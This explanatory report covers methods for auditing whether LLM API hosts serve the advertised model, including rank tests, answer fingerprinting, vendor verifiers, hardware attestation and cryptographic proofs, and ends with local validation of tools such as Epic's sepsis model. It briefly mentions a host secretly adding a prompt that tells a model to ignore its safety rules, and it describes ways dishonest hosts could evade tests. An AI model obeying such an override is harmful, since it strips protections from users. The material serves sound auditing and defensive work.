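Model equality testing sends the same prompt ten times, which customers rarely do, so a dishonest host could easily recognize and evade it. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that sends the host each prompt only once. The prompts resemble ordinary traffic because they come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The tester then runs each prompt 100 times through the reference copy on their own machine.

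The tester then runs each reply through the reference copy to measure how predictable it was. The copy ranks each token in the reply among all possible next tokens, with 1 for the most likely. The reply's score is the average logarithm of these ranks, so more predictable replies score lower.

The next step is to place the endpoint's reply among the reference replies to the same prompt. If $m$ is the number of reference replies, the endpoint's reply to prompt $i$ gets the rank

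$$r_i=\frac{1}{m}\left(\text{number scoring lower}+U_i\times\text{number scoring the same}\right)$$

where $U_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If 62 of the 100 reference replies score lower, 4 score the same and $U_i$ is 0.5, the rank is 0.64.

If the endpoint runs the same model with the same settings, its reply is simply one more draw from the same distribution and is equally likely to land anywhere in the order. Over many prompts, the ranks should therefore be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A compressed model that chose odd tokens too often would produce too many high ranks, and a model running at too low a temperature would produce too many low ones. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how uneven the spread is:

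$$\omega^2=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(r_{(k)}-\frac{k-0.5}{n}\right)^2+\frac{1}{12n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of prompts and $r_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest rank. With four prompts, evenly spaced ranks would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, giving an $\omega^2$ of about 0.02. Ranks of 0.55, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.95 would give an $\omega^2$ of about 0.36. Even that lopsided result would not be significant with only four prompts. The experiments used 100.

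Zhu and colleagues compared their rank test with model equality testing, allowing each method 100 requests to the endpoint. They varied the share of requests that went to an altered model from none to all, and averaged the detection rate over that range. For 4-bit versions of three small models, the rank test averaged 39% on Gemma, 64% on Llama and 59% on Mistral, while model equality testing averaged 21%, 63% and 50%. Neither method could reliably detect 8-bit versions. The rank test's averages were much higher, at 86% to 90%, when the host had secretly added a prompt telling the model to ignore its safety rules.

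The two methods mostly agreed on real endpoints. They disagreed about Mistral-7B at Hugging Face, which model equality testing flagged every time because the endpoint left out the space at the start of each reply. The missing space shifted every character one place to the left and ruined the position-by-position comparison, so a customer who acted on the result would have accused the host of serving the wrong model. With the space restored, the detection rate dropped to 21%, close to the rank test's 19%.

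Ordinary-looking prompts make a test harder to recognize, but a host could still evade it. Zhu and colleagues did not try their method against a host that knew exactly how it worked and sent a substitute model only the prompts least likely to reveal the switch. The tester also has to know the host's sampling settings. *API-TAIL* warns that comparing an endpoint with a single reference set-up confuses legitimate choices of settings with substitution.

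Both tests need many replies because they compare distributions. *DiFR* (2025) notes that generation is nearly deterministic when the tester and host use the same random seed, which makes it much harder for a wrong model to pass. The host would have to cooperate.

### Fingerprints from one-word answers

Language models are bad at choosing at random, and their biases differ. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked each model 30 times for a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max always answered 42. Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47, Llama 3.3 mostly chose 53, and GPT-4o divided its answers among 42, 37 and 57.

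Bruckner used this habit to fingerprint models with ten such tasks, each in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. The tasks included picking a random color, animal or city and flipping a coin.

In the other tasks, the tester asks for numbers, letters, words and favorites. The tester then compares the endpoint's answers with those of a trusted reference using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. Across 165 models, the median distance was 0.140 between two halves of the same model's answers, 0.227 between two hosts of the same model, and 0.463 between different models.

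The tester has to choose a threshold distance above which an endpoint fails. A lower threshold accepts fewer endpoints that serve a different model but rejects more genuine ones. The equal error rate, measured at the threshold where these two errors are equally common, was 7.3% with all 40 combinations of task and language and 10.6% with eight of them, which take about 120 requests. A check of 240 requests costs a few cents at most.

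Even with an error rate of 7.3%, most of the full test's accusations could be false if few hosts cheat. If 50 of 1,000 endpoints served the wrong model, the test would catch about 46 of them but also flag about 69 of the 950 honest ones, so about 60% of its accusations would be false. The published error rate is probably too low, because the genuine comparisons used two halves of the same set of answers. When the reference came from a different host, the AUC fell from 0.971 to 0.880. The impostors were also other models from the survey, whereas a dishonest host might serve a compressed copy of the advertised model, which is much harder to detect.

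Bruckner compared 34 pairs of hosts and found ten whose answers were suspiciously far apart, meaning the distance between them exceeded the 5th percentile of distances between different models. A pair can exceed that cutoff and still be closer than most pairs of different models, so Bruckner overstates the finding by writing that these ten pairs differ more than two distinct models typically do. One pair, Llama 3.2 3B at Cloudflare and at Parasail, was far apart by any standard, with a distance of 0.716.

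Bruckner also found that Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, was at a distance of 0.141 from the open model Qwen3-235B, about what would be expected between two samples from the same model. Bruckner presents this as a statistical observation, not an accusation of fraud, and did not contact the companies before publication.

The questions are so ordinary that a host would struggle to filter them out, particularly if the tester rewords them each time. Bruckner did not test whether rewording changes the fingerprint and left that to future work. The method also excludes models that always reason before answering, including many of the newest ones. It is easy to use on other models. *How to Verify an LLM API Is Real*, a post by the slide-making company Tosea.ai, offers a free browser version that sends about 200 requests, which cost roughly half a cent in total.

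### Moonshot's tests of other hosts

Model providers have their own reason to check hosts, since users may blame the model when a host runs it badly. Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi models, so any company with enough hardware can host them. Moonshot's *K2 Vendor Verifier* tests how well hosts handle tool calls, which are structured requests a model makes to other software, for example to search a database.

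The verifier sends a host 4,000 requests and compares the replies with those of Moonshot's own endpoint. One score shows whether the two make tool calls in response to the same requests:

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of requests for which both made a call, $FP$ the number for which only the host did, and $FN$ the number for which only Moonshot did. Moonshot's endpoint doesn't fully agree with itself from one run to the next. For the version of Kimi K2 in the table, its average score against its own earlier replies was 84%, so Moonshot accepts anything above 80%. The other score, schema accuracy, is the share of a host's tool calls that follow the required format. These are some of the results from 15 November 2025:

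| Host or software | Agreement with Moonshot ($F_1$) | Tool calls made | Schema accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Reference | 1,274 | 100% |
| Fireworks | Above 80% | 1,453 | 100% |
| DeepInfra | Above 80% | 1,365 | 100% |
| vLLM (open-source serving software) | Above 80% | 1,325 | 76.00% |
| Together AI | Above 80% | 1,266 | 71.96% |
| Groq | 69.52% | 1,042 | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.60% | 644 | 84.47% |

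A customer choosing by price would not have known that Nebius's endpoint made half as many tool calls as Moonshot's. The two scores also measure different problems. Groq's endpoint always formatted its calls correctly but often made them in response to the wrong requests. Together AI's made calls at the right times, but more than a quarter of them had formatting errors. DeepInfra did well on both scores, although Stability Monitor had recorded almost constant changes at its endpoint for the same model that month, so an endpoint can evidently change often and still make tool calls correctly.

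Moonshot later released a broader test, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, alongside its K2.6 model. It has six parts:

- a preliminary check that the endpoint enforces the right settings, which it must pass before the rest can begin
- OCRBench, a five-minute test of reading text in images
- MMMU Pro, which tests whether the host prepares images correctly
- AIME2025, a set of competition mathematics problems with long answers, which can expose memory faults and damage from compression
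- the tool-call test from the earlier verifier
- SWE-Bench, a programming test that Moonshot runs itself and has not released

A full run took Moonshot AI about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. That is reasonable for a host preparing to launch a model, but too slow for a customer who wants to check an endpoint every hour.

### When the software is at fault

A host can score poorly on Moonshot's test because of faults unrelated to the weights. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer describes running the genuine Kimi K2 weights on vLLM, which many hosts use. The engineer's copy made 218 successful tool calls on the test, compared with 1,286 for Moonshot's endpoint.

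The engineer found three causes. vLLM was dropping a setting that adds a marker to show the model that its turn has begun, so the model often continued the user's text instead of answering it. When an earlier message was empty, vLLM converted it into a list, and the list's text ended up in the prompt. When the model labeled a tool call in a slightly unusual way, vLLM failed to read the label and discarded the whole call.

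Moonshot fixed the first two problems by changing files it had published with the model. A host that had followed the original files exactly could therefore have failed Moonshot's test. After the fixes, successful calls rose to 1,007 out of 1,325 attempts.

Most of the remaining errors occurred because the model called tools that were not available for the current request. Moonshot's own endpoint prevents this with a component called the "Enforcer", which restricts the model to the available tools. vLLM had no equivalent at the time, so Moonshot's perfect schema accuracy was partly due to its serving software. Four commercial hosts had schema accuracies of 72% to 73%, close to those of vLLM and SGLang, another open-source serving program. These hosts may have been running the genuine weights on standard software.

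### A provider that examines its competitors

Moonshot sells access to Kimi through its own endpoint, so the hosts it tests are also its competitors. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* presents the test results and, on the same page, promotes the company's official endpoint as offering "a major performance boost" for tool calls. Moonshot also chooses the tests and the pass marks. It counts a host's decision about when to make a tool call as correct only if its own endpoint made the same decision, so a host would lose points for making a better one.

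There are still good arguments for letting Moonshot check hosts. It knows how the model should behave, and it can repair faults in the published files, as it did in the vLLM case. It also gives hosts early access to new models so that they can test their systems before customers arrive. The published results include perfect schema scores for several competitors, which suggests that discrediting them is not Moonshot's only aim. Outsiders can repeat much of the work, because Moonshot has released the code and half of the test requests. EvalScope's *k2 verifier* reimplements the checks, though it still compares hosts with Moonshot's recorded answers.

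An independent tester can avoid this conflict by running the published weights itself. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models and hosts, does this for its Endpoint Accuracy Index, launched in August 2026. It runs the same tests on each endpoint and on its own reference copy, covering tool calling, difficult academic questions and recall from long documents. It then reports the endpoint's score as a percentage of the reference copy's. It also publishes the commands it used to set up each reference copy, so a host that disputes a result can check the setup for mistakes.

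The first results again pointed to settings and software. Some GLM-5.2 endpoints scored at most half as high as the reference on the academic questions because they cut replies off before the model had finished reasoning. Some gpt-oss-120b endpoints scored 22% on tool calling, compared with 37% for the reference. Most DeepSeek V4 Pro endpoints matched the reference within the margin of error.

The differences for Kimi K3, released in July 2026, are smaller still. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* lists 11 hosts with scores between 95% and 101% of the reference. Moonshot's endpoint scored 100%, and two competitors scored 101%. These figures show that a competitor can match Moonshot's endpoint on a test that doesn't use Moonshot's own answers as the standard. They don't prove that hosting has improved, because the index and the K2 verifier use different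 models and tests.

Running an independent reference copy of a model is expensive. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* lists eight of Nvidia's B300 chips for the reference copy of Kimi K3, and 16 GB200 chips for that of another open model, Muse Spark Open. Few employers or small software firms could justify that expense for an occasional check. The published results also describe an endpoint only as it was when tested, so a customer would still need one of the cheap change-detection methods to know whether it has changed since.

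### When the weights are private

Model equality testing and fingerprinting can use any trusted source of replies as their reference. The rank test needs the model's weights to look up how likely each token was. For a closed model, the best available reference is therefore the provider's official endpoint.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", which resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without documenting where their replies come from. They found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 academic papers. They tested 24 endpoints at three of the services, and 11 failed a fingerprint check. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% correctly through Google's official endpoint and about 37% through the resellers.

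A low score shows that a reseller's endpoint doesn't reproduce the official one, but unstable service could be the cause. Zhang and colleagues treat a result as evidence of substitution only if the fingerprint matches a specific other model, and even then as supporting evidence, not proof. A reseller that passes could also change its source the next day. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) goes further by estimating which model a reseller has substituted and for what share of requests, but it still needs a trusted endpoint for comparison.

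Nobody outside the provider can check the official endpoint in the same way. If OpenAI compressed a model and served that version to everyone, a reseller that passed requests on faithfully would match the official endpoint, but both would differ from the model OpenAI originally tested. Change detection might catch the switch, but only if someone had monitored the endpoint beforehand.

Bruckner measured a distance of 0.392 between GPT-4 on Microsoft's Azure and GPT-4 from OpenAI, well above the usual distance between two hosts of one model. If GPT-4's weights were public, a tester could run a reference copy and see which endpoint was closer to it. OpenAI has never published them, so a customer who notices the difference has to ask the two companies and trust their answers.

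## Proof supplied by the host

Tests on an endpoint's outputs need no help from the host, but Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that such tests are too weak to catch a host that quietly serves a slightly cheaper model. They propose that hosts use secure hardware to prove which model they are running.

### The case against testing outputs

Cai and colleagues tried several kinds of output test on compressed models. In one, they trained text classifiers to tell a model's replies from those of its 8-bit version, with 10,000 training examples per version. Earlier work had used the same approach to tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy. For four models and their 8-bit versions, accuracy stayed between 48% and 52%, no better than guessing.

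Benchmarks were little better at revealing compression. Llama-3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU before compression and 77.8% after it, and the compressed copy scored higher on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Asking a model to identify itself produced only a family name and a developer, and a hidden instruction could usually change even those. Model equality testing rarely detected 8-bit compression in the smaller models. It detected compression more often in larger ones, but if the host sent only 20% of requests to the compressed copy, the test flagged the host about as often as it would have flagged an honest one.

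In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai and colleagues found log probabilities more informative, but in March 2025 four of the 11 hosts they surveyed returned none. The paper's two versions differ on how useful log probabilities are. In one, they call log probabilities the strongest software technique. In the conference abstract, they call all software-only methods "fundamentally unreliable" and attribute this to random variation in log probabilities.

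That harsher claim goes too far. The log probability tracking that Chauvin's team published later averages out much of that variation and can catch very small changes. But it can't establish which model the host was running to begin with. Cai and colleagues' argument has held up better there, since the later rank test could not reliably detect 8-bit compression either. Better statistics also don't help against a host that recognizes the test prompts. Proof from the host is therefore most useful to a customer who suspects deliberate cheating, because cheap output tests can already find many honest mistakes.

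### Attestation by secure hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a chip that runs software in isolation, so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter what happens inside. Intel and AMD build TEEs into server processors, and Nvidia has added them to its recent AI chips. Attestation is a signed statement from this hardware about the software it is running. Cai and colleagues built an endpoint of this kind for Llama-3 8B, which works roughly as follows:

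1. The host starts a protected virtual machine, and the processor computes a hash of its start-up files and settings. A hash is a short string calculated from data, and changing a single bit of the data produces a completely different string.
2. A small program among the start-up files checks the disk, which holds the operating system and the serving software. The disk's expected hash is one of the start-up settings, so the host can't replace the software without changing the hash from step 1.
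3. The serving software hashes the model's weights and checks that they are the ones that belong to the model's name.
4. The software creates a pair of encryption keys inside the TEE. The user connects with the public key, which prevents the host from showing a genuine report and then answering from another machine.
5. The processor signs the hash from step 1. The user checks the signature with the chip maker's certificate and compares the hash with the value expected from the published software.

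The serving software has to be open source, because a user learns nothing from the hash of a program that nobody outside can read. The model can stay private, but then the user learns only that the same name always refers to the same weights, whereas anyone can calculate the right hash for public weights. Even so, if an auditor recorded the hash when testing a closed model, customers could later confirm that they were getting the weights the auditor had tested.

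In Cai and colleagues' test on one Nvidia H100 chip, the TEE caused a modest slowdown. With a single request at a time, it reduced output from 117 to 99 tokens per second, or 15%. With 64 requests at once, which is closer to how a commercial host works, it reduced total output by 3%, from 971 to 943 tokens per second. Under that load, the wait for the first token rose by 16%, from 68 to 79 milliseconds. The test used a model with 8 billion parameters, which fits on one chip, so it doesn't show how much a TEE would slow a large model that has to pass data among many chips.

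Attestation moves the user's trust from the host to the hardware manufacturer. The user also has to trust that the TEE has no exploitable flaws (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*) and that somebody competent has read the published software.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust a chip maker. The host publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that ties the host to one set of weights. It then supplies a proof with each reply that the reply follows from those weights and the user's prompt. A proof that also hides the weights is called a zero-knowledge proof.

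Most of the computation in a language model is matrix multiplication, and every entry in the result is a sum of products. Many proof systems check these sums with the sumcheck protocol, which spares the user from adding up all the terms. Suppose the host claims that $g(x,y)=2x+3y+xy$ adds up to 11 over the four cases in which $x$ and $y$ are each 0 or 1. It first adds up over $y$ alone and sends the user the result:

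$$g(x,0)+g(x,1)=5x+3$$

At $x=0$ and $x=1$ this formula gives 3 and 8, which add up to 11 as claimed. The user then picks a random value for $x$, say 4, where the formula gives 23. The host replies with $g(4,y)=7y+8$, and the user checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 8 and 15, add up to 23. Finally, the user picks a random $y$, say 5, and confirms that $g(4,5)$ is 43.

A host that falsely claimed a total of 12 would have to send a wrong formula in some round. Two different straight lines meet at one point at most, so checking the formula at a point chosen randomly from an enormous range would almost certainly expose the error. Each round removes one variable, so a sum of about a million terms takes only 20 rounds. In a real proof, the host also has to show that the values behind the final check match its commitment. For operations that aren't sums, such as turning raw scores into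 probabilities, the proof uses tables of permitted inputs and outputs.

Proofs are difficult to supply because they take the host a lot of computation. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Checking a proof is much faster. For a 7-billion-parameter model, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for zkLLM to produce a proof and 2.4 seconds to verify it.

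Some published estimates are much higher. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, list the 803 seconds as the time to validate a proof, and calculate that validating a 2,000-token reply would take 18 days. Their calculation assumes a separate proof for every new token, but Xia and colleagues describe recent systems that prove a whole reply at once.

Proving has since become much faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for 6.4 cents. This took about 0.02 seconds per token, compared with 0.39 for zkLLM on a model less than half the size, although the newer chip accounts for some of the difference. Proving still takes 41 to 50 times as long as generating the reply. The proof is 135 MiB and takes 19 seconds to check on a single processor core.

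The customer also gets a slightly different model. Sable can only prove exact integer arithmetic, so the host has to serve an integer version of the model that multiplies 8-bit numbers. The integer version of Qwen2.5-32B predicted the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. On two benchmarks, integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored at most 1.7 points lower than the originals. A customer who objects to undisclosed compression might accept the integer version because the host discloses the change.

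Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights, so Solberg intends the system for auditors of open models. FlashProve, which Anthropic published in November 2026, hides the weights. According to Solberg, it can prove the output of the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick with about 19 MB per request. But its default setting checks only one token, and it doesn't check random sampling.

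*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a proof that takes less computation than zkLLM's but provides less certainty. The host commits to all the intermediate values of a computation, which takes about 6 milliseconds, and then reveals only a small part of them. The guarantee depends on an assumption about how internal values differ between models, whereas zkLLM's depends on cryptography.

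### Hashes of the model's internal values

TOPLOC, developed mainly at the company Prime Intellect, requires the host to supply a compact record of the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each token. Every 32 tokens, the host keeps the 128 largest activations from the last layer, because rounding affects large values least. It then finds a polynomial that passes through all 128 pairs of position and value, and stores the polynomial's coefficients. Each coefficient takes two bytes, whereas storing a pair directly would take six, so the record for every 32 tokens takes 258 bytes.

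To check the proof, the user runs the prompt and the finished reply through a reference copy and compares the 128 values. Computers store each value as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. A reply fails if more than 38 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much. When Ong and colleagues ran the same model on different chips and software, at most 28 exponents differed. Adding a hidden instruction to praise tacos changed at least 67 exponents, and using a different model changed at least 125.

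The gap between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic was much smaller, and might be reliable only when the user's chips and software match the host's. A host could also cheat by writing the reply with a small model and then running the large model over the finished text to produce valid hashes. This saves money because a model can read a finished text several times faster than it can write one. TOPLOC therefore shows that the advertised model processed the reply, but not which model wrote it.

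### Re-running the host's replies

Another approach is to repeat the host's computation on a reference copy of the model. Comparing the two replies as text fails because one early difference changes everything that follows. When Cai and colleagues sent 100 requests to commercial hosts at temperature zero, no reply exactly matched the one from their own copy. Token-DiFR, the main method in *DiFR*, avoids this problem by feeding the host's reply into the reference copy and judging each token given the text before it.

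At higher temperatures the user also needs the host's random seed, the number from which software generates its "random" choices. Many serving programs add random noise to each token's raw score and pick the highest total. With the same seed, the user can recreate the noise and calculate how far the host's token $t^*$ falls short of the expected token $\hat t$:

$$\delta=(z_{\hat t}+T g_{\hat t})-(z_{t^*}+T g_{t^*})$$

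Here $z$ is the raw score, $g$ the noise and $T$ the temperature. Suppose the screening model gives a CV raw scores of 2.0 for "7" and 1.9 for "8", the noise values are 0.3 and 0.9, and the temperature is 1. The totals are 2.3 and 2.8, so the host should have returned "8". If it returned "7", $\delta$ is 0.5, which is large if rounding normally moves the totals by only a few hundredths.

An honest host's tokens matched the expected ones over 98% of the time. A single mismatch means little, so the user averages $\delta$ over many tokens. About 300 tokens were enough to detect 4-bit compression almost perfectly. Detecting 8-bit compression of only the model's stored working memory took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 was hard to detect in one model when the comparison had to allow for different chips.

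Anyone with a reference copy of the model can already use Token-DiFR at temperature zero without asking the host. But a dishonest host could run the genuine model only for temperature-zero requests.

### What each method costs and proves

| Method | Extra work for the host | Work for the user | What the host has to agree to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | 3% to 15% less output in one test | Check a signature and a hash | Use suitable chips and open serving software |
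| Cryptographic proof (Sable) | 41 to 50 times the time needed for the reply | 19 to 56 seconds on one processor core | Serve an integer version and generate proofs |
| TOPLOC | 0.26 milliseconds per token | One pass through a reference copy | Modify its software and send the hashes |
| Token-DiFR | None | One pass through a reference copy | Accept seeds and disclose its sampling method |

A small software firm could check an attestation, and perhaps a cryptographic proof. TOPLOC and Token-DiFR require the model's weights and enough hardware to run it, so only the model provider could use these methods to check a closed model. The firm would not have to check every reply, since occasional samples can reveal a systematic fault.

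At best, these methods prove which model ran, not that it behaves well. If the screening model marks applicants down for a gap in their employment, the attestation will still have a valid signature and the cryptographic proof will pass. The evidence also covers only the endpoint, so the employer would learn nothing from it about the software firm's own scoring rules. The employer would also have to rely on the firm to pass the evidence on.

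### What hosts offer in 2026

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling models in use and found that the underlying technology for 15 of them was already in production at a major provider. This finding covers only whether the technology exists. Ansari adds that it assumes a cooperative host, which is a serious limitation for a customer who wants proof because they don't trust the host.

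Cryptographic proofs reached the market in August 2026, when the start-up Attestable launched with $20 million in funding, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. Xia and colleagues report that its system proves replies from Gemma 4 31B at 53 tokens per second on one H100, with proofs of 4 to 8 MiB. The system handles up to 16,000 tokens at a time and, like Sable, relies on integer arithmetic. Sable is free to use, so any host of a supported open model could offer proofs if customers would pay for the extra computing.

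Token-DiFR would be the easiest for hosts to adopt. vLLM already accepts a seed with each request, so a host running vLLM would only need to let customers set the seed and confirm that it hasn't changed the sampling code.

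## Testing whether a model is good enough for one particular use

An employer that wants to know whether a screening tool ranks its applicants well needs local validation, which means testing the tool on the employer's own cases and in its own setting.

### Why a genuine, unchanged model can fail

A software firm that advertises 95% accuracy for its hiring tool measured it on one set of job applications, which may be very different from the next customer's. A tool that works well for office jobs may misread the CVs of nurses, who list licences and wards instead of projects. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, use the term "external validity" for whether evidence about a system extends to the people, circumstances, time periods and workflows where it will be used. They also warn that employers mostly see only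 how the people they hired perform, so a tool that predicts well among past employees may be wrong about the kinds of applicants the employer used to reject.

The cases can also change after a successful test. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 publications, calls a shift in the inputs "data drift" and a change in how inputs relate to predictions "concept drift". A model that scores CVs faces data drift if applicants start writing them with chatbots, and it may face concept drift if the employer redesigns the job, since the same CV may then deserve a different score. The right answers are often missing while a system is in use, so monitoring software commonly tracks drift as a substitute for accuracy.

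The number of alerts a model produces is an imperfect substitute for a measure of its accuracy. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) followed one unchanged model through the first weeks of COVID-19. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Total alerts rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan paused its alerts after nurses complained. But the hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average and may have needed more alerts. The study did not measure accuracy, so it does not show whether the model had become worse.

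Staff also change how they work with a system. A recruiter who used to read every CV may, after a few months, read only those with high scores, so nobody catches the good applicants the tool marks down. The tool makes as many mistakes as before, but more of them affect applicants. In a hospital, staff habits can also affect a model's inputs, as happened with one widely used model.

### The Epic sepsis model

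Epic Systems sells records software to more than half of US hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that causes organs to fail. The model uses the patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic built and tested it on 405,000 patient encounters. Epic's documents gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Here, AUC is the chance that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't.

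In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the model. They took 38,455 stays at the university's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019, used clinical criteria to identify which patients had sepsis, and compared the results with the scores the model had calculated every 15 minutes. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays (7%), and the model's AUC was 0.63.

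Michigan's hospitals sent an alert when the score reached 6, which was within the range Epic recommended. At that threshold the model raised alerts for 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. It caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases and missed the other 1,709. About 12% of the patients with alerts had sepsis, so staff would have to examine eight patients to find one case. If they re-examined patients at every alert, looking for sepsis within the next four hours, they would need 109 evaluations per case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Only 183 of the 843 patients whom the model caught had not already received timely antibiotics.

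Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a team that wants to flag more possible cases, and that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. It also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health, in South Carolina, that associated the model with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. The low threshold helps explain the false alarms, although a higher one would have missed even more cases. But the choice of threshold can't explain the low AUC, because the AUC covers all possible thresholds.

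In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, gives two reasons for the gap, both concerning how Epic defined sepsis. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. Singh adds that Epic's analysis was not wrong, since Epic and the researchers had measured different things. A hospital that read only Epic's figure would not have known about this difference.

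Later work at Michigan showed how much timing matters. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, recalculated the model's accuracy for 77,582 stays, each time excluding more of the late scores:

| Scores included | AUC | Share of sepsis cases caught | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
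| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing. The model's inputs included antibiotic orders, so some of its apparent ability to predict sepsis came from doctors who already suspected it. The model also had less data early in a stay, which may account for part of the drop in AUC. The same model could therefore score better or worse at another hospital simply because doctors there ordered tests and drugs earlier or later.

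Epic had started work on a second version in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in 2022. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports that Epic also adopted an international consensus definition of sepsis. Hospitals can train the new version on their own past patients.

The new version performs better, but its performance still varies between sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had trained it locally. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same sites. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the threshold at 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could set it at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold,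 it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. Between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged at these thresholds had sepsis.

The model did worst at the two sites that were each a single specialist referral centre, where patients had more complicated illnesses. An earlier study of the first version at nine hospitals also found weaker results where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend that every hospital run its own validation. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

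### What a small test can establish

Few deployers have 38,000 recorded outcomes. Suppose the employer checks 300 randomly chosen applications and finds that the tool handled all of them correctly. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the cases are independent, the probability of a clean result is $(1-p)^{300}$. For a failure rate of 1%, this is

$$0.99^{300}\approx 0.049$$

A tool that failed 1% of the time or more would therefore pass this test less than 5% of the time, so the employer can reasonably conclude that the failure rate is probably below 1%. When a test finds no failures, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate. With 100 cases the limit is about 3%, and with 30 it is close to 10%.

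This reasoning holds only for job applications like those in the sample. If 15 of the 300 applicants had gaps in their employment, finding no failures among them would only rule out a failure rate above about 18% for that group. An employer worried about a particular group has to deliberately include more of its members and report their results separately. Rare outcomes cause the same problem. At Michigan's sepsis rate, 300 random patients would include about 21 with sepsis, and a model that caught 13 of them could plausibly have a true detection rate from 41% to 79%.

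Detecting a decline takes more cases. Suppose the tool was right 95% of the time last year and is right 90% of the time now. If the employer labels $n$ random cases from each period, the standard error of the difference between the two measured accuracies, which is its typical random variation, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95\times 0.05+0.90\times 0.10}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.1375}{n}}$$

A two-sided test at the 5% level reports a change when the measured difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an 80% chance of reaching that point, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.80 in total. Setting 0.05 equal to 2.80 standard errors gives

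$$n=\frac{2.80^2\times 0.1375}{0.05^2}\approx 431$$

The employer therefore needs about 430 labelled cases in each period, or 860 altogether. Detecting a fall to 80% would take only about 72 cases per period, but detecting a fall to 93% would take about 2,200. A small employer may not receive that many applications in a year.

### Labelling only the decisions that changed

The employer doesn't need most of those labels to find out whether a new version of the tool is worse than the old one. When both versions make the same decision on a case, they are both right or both wrong, so that case can't affect the difference in their accuracy. Balachandran (2026) builds a testing method on this fact in *Pay Only for Disagreement*. For right-or-wrong decisions, the change in accuracy can't exceed the share of cases on which the versions disagree.

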